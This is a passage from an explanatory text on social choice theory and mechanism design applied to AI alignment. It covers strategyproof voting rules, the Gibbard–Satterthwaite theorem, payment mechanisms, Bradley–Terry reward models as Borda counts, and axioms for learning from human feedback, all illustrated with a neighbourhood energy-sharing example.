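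In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of such rules. With three voters, the designer adds two fixed votes and takes the median of all five. If both fixed votes are 0, the median is the lowest of the residents' weights. If both are 1, it is the highest, which would suit a council that wants to protect whoever cares most about privacy. Moulin's rules are the only strategyproof ones that rely solely on people's ideal weights, treat everybody alike and never pick a weight that everybody would rather change.

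In the distance method, *p* = 1 gives the median, *p* = 2 the mean and *p* = ∞ the midpoint, so only the utilitarian consensus is strategyproof. A designer who wants a strategyproof version of the egalitarian consensus has to accept an approximation. The median's largest distance from anybody is at most twice the smallest possible, as lecture notes by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah explain, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee less without using chance. To see why, suppose a rule always stayed below twice the minimum. With two people at 0 and 1, it would have to choose some weight *y* strictly between them. With two people at 0 and *y*, it would have to choose a weight below *y*, but the person at *y* could then get exactly *y* by reporting 1.

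The median can also fail to protect against misreporting when there are three or more values and the designer rescales the medians to add up to 1. Suppose three residents' true weights for privacy, safety and savings are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The rescaled medians are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. If the third resident instead reports (0.63, 0.27, 0.10), the rescaled medians become 0.57, 0.31 and 0.11, and their total distance from that resident's true weights falls from 0.09 to 0.05.

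### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most choices involve options that can't be arranged along a line. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result about rules that take a ranking from each person and return one winner, without using chance or payments. Suppose there are at least three options, people may have any ranking, and every option wins for some set of reports. Then the rule is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial (University of Edinburgh lecture slides, 2026), meaning that one fixed person's first choice always wins.

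In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, C beat B under the Borda count by 25 points to 24. One of the nine voters who ranked the options B, C, A could have manipulated this result by reporting B, A, C instead. B and C would then have tied at 24, and B would have won if ties were broken alphabetically.

The proof is short for two voters. Let Anke and Bouke choose between wind parks, home generation and storage with a strategyproof rule.

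1. A winner keeps winning unless it drops in somebody's ranking. Queen Mary University of London's notes start from this lemma. Suppose wind parks win, and Anke then changes her ranking without moving anything from below wind parks to above them. If another option now won, she must have liked it less than wind parks before, or she would have gained by reporting the new ranking. She still likes it less, so she would now gain by reporting the old ranking.
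2. Unanimity counts. Every option wins for some reports, so by step 1 it also wins when both people rank it first. An option cannot win if both prefer the same alternative. If it did, they could move these two options to the top of their rankings in the same order, and by step 1 it would still win, although both ranked the alternative first.
3. Somebody controls each option. Let Anke rank wind, home, storage, and Bouke home, wind, storage. Storage cannot win, so suppose wind does. If Bouke now puts wind last, home cannot win, or he would have gained by reporting this ranking before. Storage cannot win either, because both prefer home. So wind wins although Bouke puts it last, and by step 1 it wins whenever Anke ranks it first. If home had won instead, the same argument would give Bouke control of home.
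4. One person controls everything. Suppose Anke controls wind. By step 3, either she controls home or Bouke controls storage. He cannot control storage, because wind and storage would both have to win when she ranked wind first and he ranked storage first. So she controls home, and by the same argument storage.

Shah gives the last step in this form. It applies only when there are at least three options, because majority voting is strategyproof when there are two. With three or more, a designer can restrict the preferences people may report, use chance, charge payments, or predict how people will misreport and plan for it.

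### Starting from a chosen objective

*Mechanism design* deals with planning for misreports. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the engineering side of economic theory. Designers start with a social goal and work out whether any procedure would attain it. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, likewise treats the goal as a social choice to implement. The theory provides no test of whether the goal is good. For example, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a seller who wants as much revenue as possible from bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The revenue-maximizing auction refuses bids below 50, so the seller sometimes keeps an object they have no use for, even though a bidder wants it.

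The *revelation principle* makes the search for a mechanism manageable. Suppose the council takes the mean of the three privacy weights and accepts any report between 0 and 1. The residents, who know each other well, report 0, 0.5 and 1, for a mean of 0.5. None of them can do better by changing only their own report, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. The council could instead run a program that collects true weights, works out everyone's exaggerated report and takes the mean. Nobody would gain by lying to the program, because it already exaggerates on their behalf. For any three honest weights, its result is the median of those weights and two fixed votes at 1/3 and 2/3, which is one of Moulin's rules.

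The same construction works for any mechanism and any equilibrium, so a designer need only consider procedures in which people report their private information and honesty is an equilibrium. If none of these achieves the objective, no other auction, vote or negotiation will. But a procedure in which honesty is an equilibrium can also have other equilibria with worse results.

Maskin asked when a designer can rule out the bad equilibria. In his example, an energy authority has to choose one energy source for Alice and Bob, and wants one that each ranks first or second. Their rankings depend on whether they care more about the present or the future, which they both know but the authority does not.

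| They care more about | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Authority's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Gas, oil, coal, nuclear | Nuclear, oil, coal, gas | Oil |
| The future | Nuclear, gas, coal, oil | Oil, gas, coal, nuclear | Gas |

Asking them directly fails. Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases, so she always answers "the future", and Bob always answers "the present" for the opposite reason. The authority can instead let Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

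| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Oil | Coal |
| **Bottom** | Nuclear | Gas |

If they care about the present, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, so she chooses top, which gives oil. If they care about the future, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, so he chooses right, which gives gas.

An objective can be implemented like this only if it satisfies *Maskin monotonicity*. This means that if the objective selects an option, and people's preferences then change without that option dropping below any other in anybody's ranking, the objective must still select it. The condition is necessary because nobody has gained a reason to deviate, so the old equilibrium survives and still produces the same option. With at least three people, monotonicity and *no veto power* are together sufficient. No veto power means that the objective must select an option if everybody,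 except possibly one person, ranks it first. A third person helps by making it possible to identify who deviated.

This condition rules out the egalitarian midpoint for the three residents. Suppose the first resident's ideal weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3. That resident still considers every weight above 0.4 worse than 0.4, so no weight has overtaken 0.4 in their ranking, but the midpoint moves from 0.4 to 0.45. Therefore no mechanism can implement the midpoint in Nash equilibrium. The mean fails the condition in the same way, while the median satisfies it. A designer could still aim for an approximation or use a different prediction of how people behave.

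### What payments can and cannot do

Payments are another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a thicker cable costs 900 euros and is worth 500 to Anke, 400 to Bouke and 300 to Carla. Under the simplest *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, the residents build the cable if their reported values total more than the cost. Each resident then pays the cost minus the total the others reported.

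| | Value | Reported by the others | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anke | 500 | 700 | 200 |
| Bouke | 400 | 800 | 100 |
| Carla | 300 | 900 | 0 |

Anke's report affects whether the street builds the cable but not what she pays for it. If she reports more than 200, the street builds it and she pays 200, so an honest report gets her the cable exactly when it is worth more to her than its price.

The payments add up to only 300 euros, which leaves the street 600 short. Other versions collect too much, and handing the surplus back would give people a reason to lie again. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how to balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what they expect of others. But some people would then prefer not to take part. If taking part is voluntary and a project needs unanimous consent, the chance of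 funding it approaches zero as the group grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this may be why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

The mechanism also serves only one objective, total willingness to pay. If Bouke needed the cable as much as before but could afford only 100 euros, the total would be 900 euros and the street would not build. A council that thinks his need should count regardless of his income has to choose a different objective, and may then lose the guarantee that people report honestly.

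Private information can block even a simple sale. Suppose Anke has the right to the cheap hour, which is worth *w* to her and *v* to Bouke. Each value can be anything between 0 and 1, and neither person knows the other's. The *Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem* implies that if both take part voluntarily and nobody else adds money, no mechanism can ensure a sale in every case where *v* exceeds *w*.

In a double auction, for example, they each name a price and trade at the midpoint if his is higher. If all values are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which she usually asks 2*w*/3 + 1/4 and he bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. When the hour is worth 0.5 to her and 0.7 to him, she asks 0.58 and he bids 0.55, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 0.2. They trade only if the gain is at least 0.25. On average they realise about 84% of the possible gains, and no other mechanism does better. A council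 therefore can't assume that trade between residents will lead to a good allocation, so it matters who initially gets the right to the cheap hour.

### Consequences as a space

AI developers seldom charge people for influencing a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof methods that need no payments. They assume that a person's utility from a decision is a weighted sum of the decision's features.

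Suppose the street's program decides every evening whether to keep usage data private or share it with the grid company for a discount. On ordinary evenings, keeping it private gains 2 units of privacy and loses 1 unit of savings. On peak evenings, which are half of all evenings, it gains 1 unit of privacy and loses 2 units of savings. Anke weights privacy at 0.6 and savings at 0.4, and Bouke weights them at 0.9 and 0.1.

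The *impact* of a program is its average effect on each feature compared with tossing a coin every time. It equals the average of α · (*q* − ½), where α is the difference in features between the two options and *q* is the probability of choosing the first. A person's welfare is the impact multiplied by their weights.

| Data stay private on | Impact (privacy, savings) | Anke's welfare | Bouke's welfare |
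|---|---|---|---|
| Every evening | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary evenings only | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Peak evenings only | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| No evening | −0.75, 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.60 |

These four programs are the corners of the *impact space*, and programs that choose partly at random fall between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the space results from some setting of the model's parameters. A designer can therefore choose the consequences for people first and then work back to parameters that produce them.

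Adding up utilities favours privacy every evening, with a total of 0.75. But if Anke reported weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the program would share data on peak evenings, and her true welfare would rise from 0.15 to 0.25. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain such cases by noting that a method is strategyproof exactly when it in effect offers each person a menu of impacts that depends only on other people's reports, and deploys that person's favourite. Given Bouke's report, Anke's menu contains the first two rows of the table, and her honest report gets her the one she likes less. Under the median rule for privacy weights, the third resident's menu runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and the rule picks 0.5 because it is closest to that resident's weight of 0.6.

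They describe two strategyproof methods:

- *Voting by issue:* people vote on each decision separately, and an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely. Exaggeration is pointless because a vote records only which side a person is on.
- *Random dictatorship:* the method picks one person at random and does what that person wants. With equal chances for Anke and Bouke, data stay private on all ordinary evenings and half of the peak ones. The total is 0.625, about 17% below the maximum. A single model can match these average results, at least to any desired accuracy, so nobody has to hold the lottery.

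Random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care intensely about something and the majority slightly prefers the opposite.

If developers pool everybody's comparisons in RLHF, the trained model behaves as if it picked a labeller at random for each request and followed that labeller's choice. This is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer. But under the usual model of noisy choices, a labeller who would honestly pick an answer 70% of the time gains by picking it every time.

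A designer can also maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. A floor of 0.2 for Anke would again mean sharing data on half of the peak evenings, as if her welfare counted 3.5 times as much as Bouke's. But floors also reward misreporting. If Anke claimed a privacy weight of 0.45, the program would have to share data on about 85% of peak evenings to bring her reported welfare up to the floor.

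### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which chatbot answer is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems. They then calculated how much total welfare an equal-chance random dictatorship would lose. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a decision.

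| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Securing honest reports led to smaller losses when people agreed more. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the losses limited, but 42% seems high. However, the losses are measured against a maximum that assumes honest reports, which a designer who adds up utilities cannot count on.

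On the chatbot data, covering 2,387 people, three methods (adding up utilities, RLHF and random dictatorship) each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Welfare floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

### Learning from people who may lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies an earlier stage, when a developer estimates preferences from comparisons. It shows how easily a labeller can exploit a method that maximises total welfare. Suppose one labeller values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Answer A scores (½, ½) on these features and answer B scores (¾, 0). If both labellers report honestly, the method selects A, which is worth ½ to each. If the first labeller pretends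 to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the method selects B, which is worth ¾ to that labeller and nothing to the other.

In the worst case, one labeller who misreports their values can destroy almost all the welfare the model could have produced. But Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* labellers and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare.

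Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is approximately strategyproof under further assumptions:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within the margins.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With high probability, a labeller's gain from lying is at most a constant times κ√((*d* + log *k*)/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor κ is large if the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller roughly halves the bound.

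The bound on the welfare loss has two parts. One shrinks like √(*d*/*k*) as more labellers take part, and the other grows like *k*√(*d*/*n*), so doubling the number of labellers requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part constant. The first part shrinks only on the assumption that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their average as the group grows, which would not happen in a skewed population. For example, the five residents' weights for landscape had a median of 0.2 and an average of 0.36, and a population made up of a thousand copies of those residents would have the same gap.

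A more restrictive assumption is that the model can adjust each feature independently. The street's program does not meet this assumption, because maximizing privacy reduces savings. If features were independent and the estimates perfect, the method would reduce to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. The guarantee therefore does not cover conflicts between values, which are the main difficulty in most of the examples so far.

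Designers can also train a mechanism on data and measure how much people could gain by lying to it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that this measure, called *regret*, depends on a search for the most profitable lie. A weak search can miss that lie, so a mechanism may appear resistant to lying in training and still be exploited by a more determined participant.

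### How much depends on linear utility

The result for the median on a line assumes only single-peaked preferences, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem makes no assumption about utilities. But the results on impact space and on the median-based learner assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features.

Assuming linear utilities is less restrictive than it sounds, because a designer can add features such as the square of a patient's waiting time. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms, the accuracy of predictions about kidney choices rose from 87.8% to 89.1%, and the terms helped for 56 of 77 people. They helped for only 3 of 19 people on food donations and 1 of 200 on trolley problems, probably because each person gave too few answers to estimate them. Deploying a model that treated quadratic utilities as linear would have reduced welfare by at most 4%.

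These tests compare a simple model with a slightly richer one, and both could be poor. On trolley problems, the linear model predicted only 60.1% of choices. Its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by guessing 50% every time. Errors in the estimates probably make people appear to disagree more than they do, so the 41.8% loss in that domain is the least reliable of the four.

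Adding features to each decision also cannot represent preferences about combinations of decisions. Suppose Anke thinks that a few evenings of data reveal everything about her, so that privacy is worth losing the discount only if the program protects it every evening. Her neighbours have already settled on sharing data on peak evenings, and she has the deciding vote on ordinary ones. If she votes for her true ideal, privacy on both, she loses the discount on ordinary evenings and the company still learns everything. She does better by voting to share on ordinary evenings, so voting by issue is no longer strategyproof.

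## Objectives learned from people's choices

AI developers often aggregate people's preferences without having chosen a rule for doing so. They ask people to compare pairs of options, fit a reward model that gives every option a score, and make that score the system's objective. The fitting step works as a voting rule, and the option with the highest score can differ from the majority's favourite.

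Suppose the street's residents compare three charging schedules, A, B and C. 60% of them rank the schedules A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each question shows one resident two schedules picked at random. The developer wants a single reward *r* for each schedule and uses the Bradley–Terry model from the study of Swiss train travellers, which puts the probability of choosing *y* over *z* at

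σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The developer looks for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. If *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) is the share of residents who prefer *y* to *z*, these rewards minimise the loss

*L*(*r*) = −Σ *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where the sum covers every pair in both orders. The model suits people who share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes. These residents make no mistakes but disagree, and the fit treats both situations alike.

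### Why the fit is a Borda count

An option's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly picked alternative. It ranks options in the same order as the Borda points in the example with 23 voters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted rewards rank options by Borda score, as long as there are enough comparisons and each option's reward can take any value.

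1. At the minimum, a tiny change in *r*(*y*) leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to *r*(*y*) is Σ [σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y* ≻ *z*)], summed over the alternatives *z*, so this sum must be zero.
2. The share of comparisons that the model predicts *y* will win therefore equals the share that *y* really wins, which is its Borda score.
3. If a comparison of an option with itself counts as half a win, every option faces the same opponents. The predicted share then rises with an option's reward, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward, and the reverse.

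The mathematician Ernst Zermelo already had the equation in step 2 when he worked on tournament rankings in the 1920s. For the three schedules it gives these results:

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B wins, although 60% of residents rank A first. The fitted model reproduces each schedule's average exactly but is wrong about every pair. For example, it predicts that 58% of residents would choose B over A, when only 40% would.

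B may be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. Critics reply that it favours bland options. If the majority only slightly prefers A to B, B probably gives the street more total welfare, but the comparisons don't record how strong anyone's preference is.

A routine step in preparing the data would reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects keep only the majority's answer for each pair before fitting the model, treating the other answers as noise. A then wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. This is the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. The step therefore determines which schedule the street gets, even if the engineer thinks of it as cleaning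 the data.

In RLHF, the developer then trains the AI model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to its original probability times exp(*k* · *r*), where *k* is larger if the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first. With *k* = 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, as a random dictatorship would. With *k* = 5, it gives the first answer 88% of the time and the answer that 40% of people prefer only 12% of the time.

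### Near-duplicate options

The fit handles near-copies poorly because the Borda count does. If somebody adds three reworded versions of schedule A, and residents are indifferent among the four, each version of A then wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%. A therefore comes first, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

The problem is likely to arise with language models, because the options are usually texts generated by a model, which may phrase one answer in many ways, and the number of versions compared then depends on the model. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that someone could also add near-copies on purpose. They prove that the standard method is not robust to near-copies, and propose one that weights each option by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other option. Near-copies therefore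 split one weight among themselves. If the four versions of A share the weight of one schedule, B comes first again.

In a test that used generated answers to a single prompt and language models in place of human judges, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. But the weighted method needs a measure of distance between answers, and a badly chosen measure will merge answers on which people disagree. For example, a measure based on wording might treat "charge after midnight" and "never charge after midnight" as near-copies.

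### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model also has to score options that nobody has compared. It scores them by their features, and the simplest kind uses a weighted sum. Because the same weights have to fit every comparison, the model can rank two options in the opposite order from the one everybody prefers.

Suppose two features describe a schedule: how much control it gives the grid company, and how much privacy it gives the household. Two thirds of residents like both features equally. The other third dislikes company control and doesn't care about privacy. The residents compare four schedules:

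| Schedule | Company control | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 2 | 1 |
| Partial control | 1 | 1 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 |
| Revised basic | −0.01 | 0.011 |

Everyone prefers the revised basic schedule to the basic one. For the majority, the gain in privacy slightly outweighs the loss of company control, and the minority prefers less company control. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of about 0.33 for company control and 0.21 for privacy. With these weights, the revision lowers the reward by about 0.001, so the model ranks the basic schedule higher.

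The two groups disagree about all the other pairs, which differ by much larger amounts. The fit chooses the weights mostly to resolve that disagreement, and the small difference on which everyone agrees hardly affects them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares the effect to a limited budget. Large weights increase the loss when people disagree, so comparisons in common directions, or between options that are far apart, have the most influence on how the fit sets the weights.

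Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. Any method that fits a weighted sum by minimising a convex, nondecreasing penalty for disagreement can reverse a unanimous preference. It can also fail to return the ranking formed by pairwise majorities, even when that ranking is consistent and some weighted sum could produce it. Using only the majority verdict on each pair fixes the second failure, but every rule for weighted sums that uses only those verdicts can still reverse a unanimous preference.

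Unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a large group of people, who rarely all agree. A reward model that violates unanimity could prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

### Three repairs

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the option that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that some weighted sum could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that a weighted sum can also represent each person's own ranking.

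*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops that assumption by allowing a separate correction for each option. If three options score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so the middle one can never come first. With a weight of 1, adding a correction of 1.001 to the middle option puts it first. The method keeps the total correction small and penalises the weights for each comparison they would get wrong without the corrections. This penalty is necessary because new options have no corrections, so a working system can use only the weights.

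The researchers tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. When fitted to 500 questions at a time, the weights reversed 1.39% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.51% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. These percentages come from the same comparisons used to fit the weights, so they are weak evidence of how well the weights would rank new statements.

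*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* keeps the usual training method and changes the data. The paper proves that a weighted sum respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, all differences have the same length, and at least two voters have different priorities. Even coverage is not enough if the lengths vary. In the example with the four schedules, scaling all differences to the same length would be enough to correct the error, because the comparison between the two basic schedules would then count as much as the others.

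Real comparisons are unlikely to cover all directions evenly, so a developer would have to reweight them or collect more. Even then, the result can go against the majority's preferences. The researchers doubt that this is always a fault, since following the majority exactly would mean switching completely from one group's priorities to the other's when support for the first group fell from 51% to 49%.

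### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

None of these repairs recovers the strength of people's preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

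Suppose β = 5, and 20% of residents value schedule A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When A is compared with another schedule, the 20% choose A 99% of the time, but the 80% have a weaker preference and choose the other schedule only 62% of the time. Every schedule therefore wins about half of its comparisons, even though A has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08.

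The comparisons would look the same whichever schedule the 20% cared about. If each person answers only one question, no method can identify the better schedule, and when the list is long, any method will almost always pick a different one. The loss arises because σ flattens out, so in this example one strong preference shifts the results as much as four weak ones, although it represents as much utility as ten of them.

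Gölz and colleagues prove that no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. They compare this limit with two training methods:

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β for large β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
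| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve an answer, Z, that the original model almost never gives. Suppose people usually prefer Z to two other answers, X and Y. Most people like X a little, but a tiny minority loves Y, so Y loses slightly less often than X and gets a higher reward. A model that could switch to Z would do no harm, but one that must stay close to its original behaviour can only choose between X and Y. It puts nearly all its probability on Y, which benefits almost nobody.

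*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't use scores. It searches for a way of answering, possibly random, that no alternative beats on average in pairwise comparisons. If the model can change freely, the result is a *maximal lottery*. In the street's majority cycle over safety, privacy and efficiency, each value would come first a third of the time. Among the three charging schedules, A would always win because a majority prefers it to each of the others, even if that majority hardly cares and B would give more total welfare. The method has the best worst-case guarantee, but another method may do better in a particular case.

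Asking people more informative questions could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person, but not one, reveal the full distribution of preferences in a population. A designer could then also pursue an egalitarian objective, which one comparison per person cannot support.

### Four rules built from public choices

Researchers built several allocation rules from people's choices before comparisons became a standard way to train chatbots. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The system, a demonstration that was never used in a car, learns a scoring model for each person and averages these into a single model. In a new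 dilemma, it picks the option that the averaged model scores highest. Under the model's statistical assumptions, the Borda and Copeland voting rules would pick the same option, because the averaged model treats the remaining disagreement as random variation around one opinion. That excludes a split like the one over the three schedules.

Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia then helped develop *WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends volunteers to deliver surplus food. As Ge and colleagues mention, both systems learn each person's ranking and then apply a voting rule. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built models of their own priorities, such as short trips or deliveries to poor neighbourhoods. For every donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The participants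 also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the staff nearly half of the weight. The researchers report that the process led to a fairer distribution of food and uncovered inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions.

Kidney exchanges let patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs. The profiles combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of general health. A Bradley–Terry model converted the answers into priority scores, which the algorithm used only to choose between matchings with the same number of transplants. In simulations, these priorities reduced some groups' chances of getting a kidney. The exact scores mattered little beyond the order they gave,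 which is the Borda order because each person saw every pair once.

Later work found that such answers are not always stable. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time. Researchers who ask each question only once would record some of these passing judgements as settled priorities.

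*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues, 2022) trained a rule directly to win votes. In an online game, four players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and three players have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three rules that people might propose divide it as follows:

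| Payout | To the rich player | To each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| In equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained a neural network against simulated players who imitated people's contributions and votes. New human players then tried its rule alongside each of the other three, and a majority preferred it in each comparison. The network's rule resembled the last rule in the table but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. In a later study of a shared resource, Koster and colleagues trained a rule to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. That rule also redistributed, and it left the players richer and more equal.

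### Does winning a vote make a rule express a society's values?

Koster's players had money at stake. With one rich player and three poor ones, a rule that favours the poor can win three votes to one even if everybody votes only for their own gain. Training on votes from groups with three rich players and one poor player might produce a different rule, even if the players had the same ideas of fairness. A designer could test for self-interest by varying the mix of players, or by asking people to vote before they know how many coins they will get.

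There is still a good case for the vote. The players had experienced the rules they voted on, so they knew the consequences better than people who fill in a questionnaire about fairness. A majority vote can also make a rule legitimate for the group that lives under it. But legitimacy doesn't make a value embodied, because on van de Poel's account a design embodies a value only if its designers made it for that value. Koster's team designed the rule to be popular, so its help for poorer players is at first a realised value. It would become an embodied value if a community examined the rule and kept it because it helps poorer players.

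The people who compared kidney patients had nothing to gain from their answers, so it is more plausible that they were expressing values. But they were not a cross-section of those affected. Conitzer and colleagues note that the study recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and argue that the choice of whom to ask deserves much more attention. The data also can't show whether someone ranked a heavy drinker lower because a transplant might help that patient less or because the patient seemed less deserving, and a hospital might accept only the first reason.

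A society can also reject what most of its members choose in a survey. Moral Machine respondents tended to spare the young over the old, but in 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between people by age or other personal features in unavoidable accidents. The survey choices and the commission's rule are both evidence of what people value. The survey recorded quick choices between two pictures, while the commission had to give reasons for a rule that would apply to everyone.

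People can also give such reasons once they see what a learned rule does. Before adopting schedule B, the council could show residents that 60% of them prefer A and that A is the last choice of the other 40%. If most of the 60% then accept B to spare their neighbours the schedule they like least, the council has a reason for B that it could not have learned from the comparisons. If they refuse, the choice of B came from the Borda count rather than from the residents.

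## Turning values into rules

A council that has settled on an objective still needs rules that promote it. A levy, a subsidy and a ban could all be meant to make households more equal, yet have quite different effects. Researchers have developed ways to score such rules, search for better ones, and build them into the environments where programs learn.

### The degree of alignment

Sierra and colleagues score a norm by how it changes the results of actions. A 20% income tax, for example, means that receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has less money. A *path* is a series of such steps, each starting where the previous one ended. For a given person, the degree of alignment of norm *n* with value *v* is the average preference change per step, over all paths *p* in the world that the norm creates:

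Algn(*n*, *v*) = Σₚ Σₜ Prf(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / Σₚ length(*p*)

A positive degree of alignment means the norm moves the system, on average, towards states the person prefers with respect to the value. The degree varies between people because their preferences differ. Subtracting one norm's degree from another's gives their relative alignment.

Most systems have far too many paths to list, so the sampled version draws *x* random paths of *l* steps each, adds up the preference changes and divides by *x* · *l*. Sierra and colleagues used 20,000 paths of ten steps.

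### Three taxes on the shared cable

They tried the measure on the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three rules, which were no tax, a stepped tax and a proportional tax. The stepped tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3 euros, 3 euros from a gain of 6, and 5 euros from a gain of 9. The proportional tax takes a third of every gain. The table shows what households A and B on the street with the shared cable would keep.

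| | No tax | Stepped tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only A charges | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
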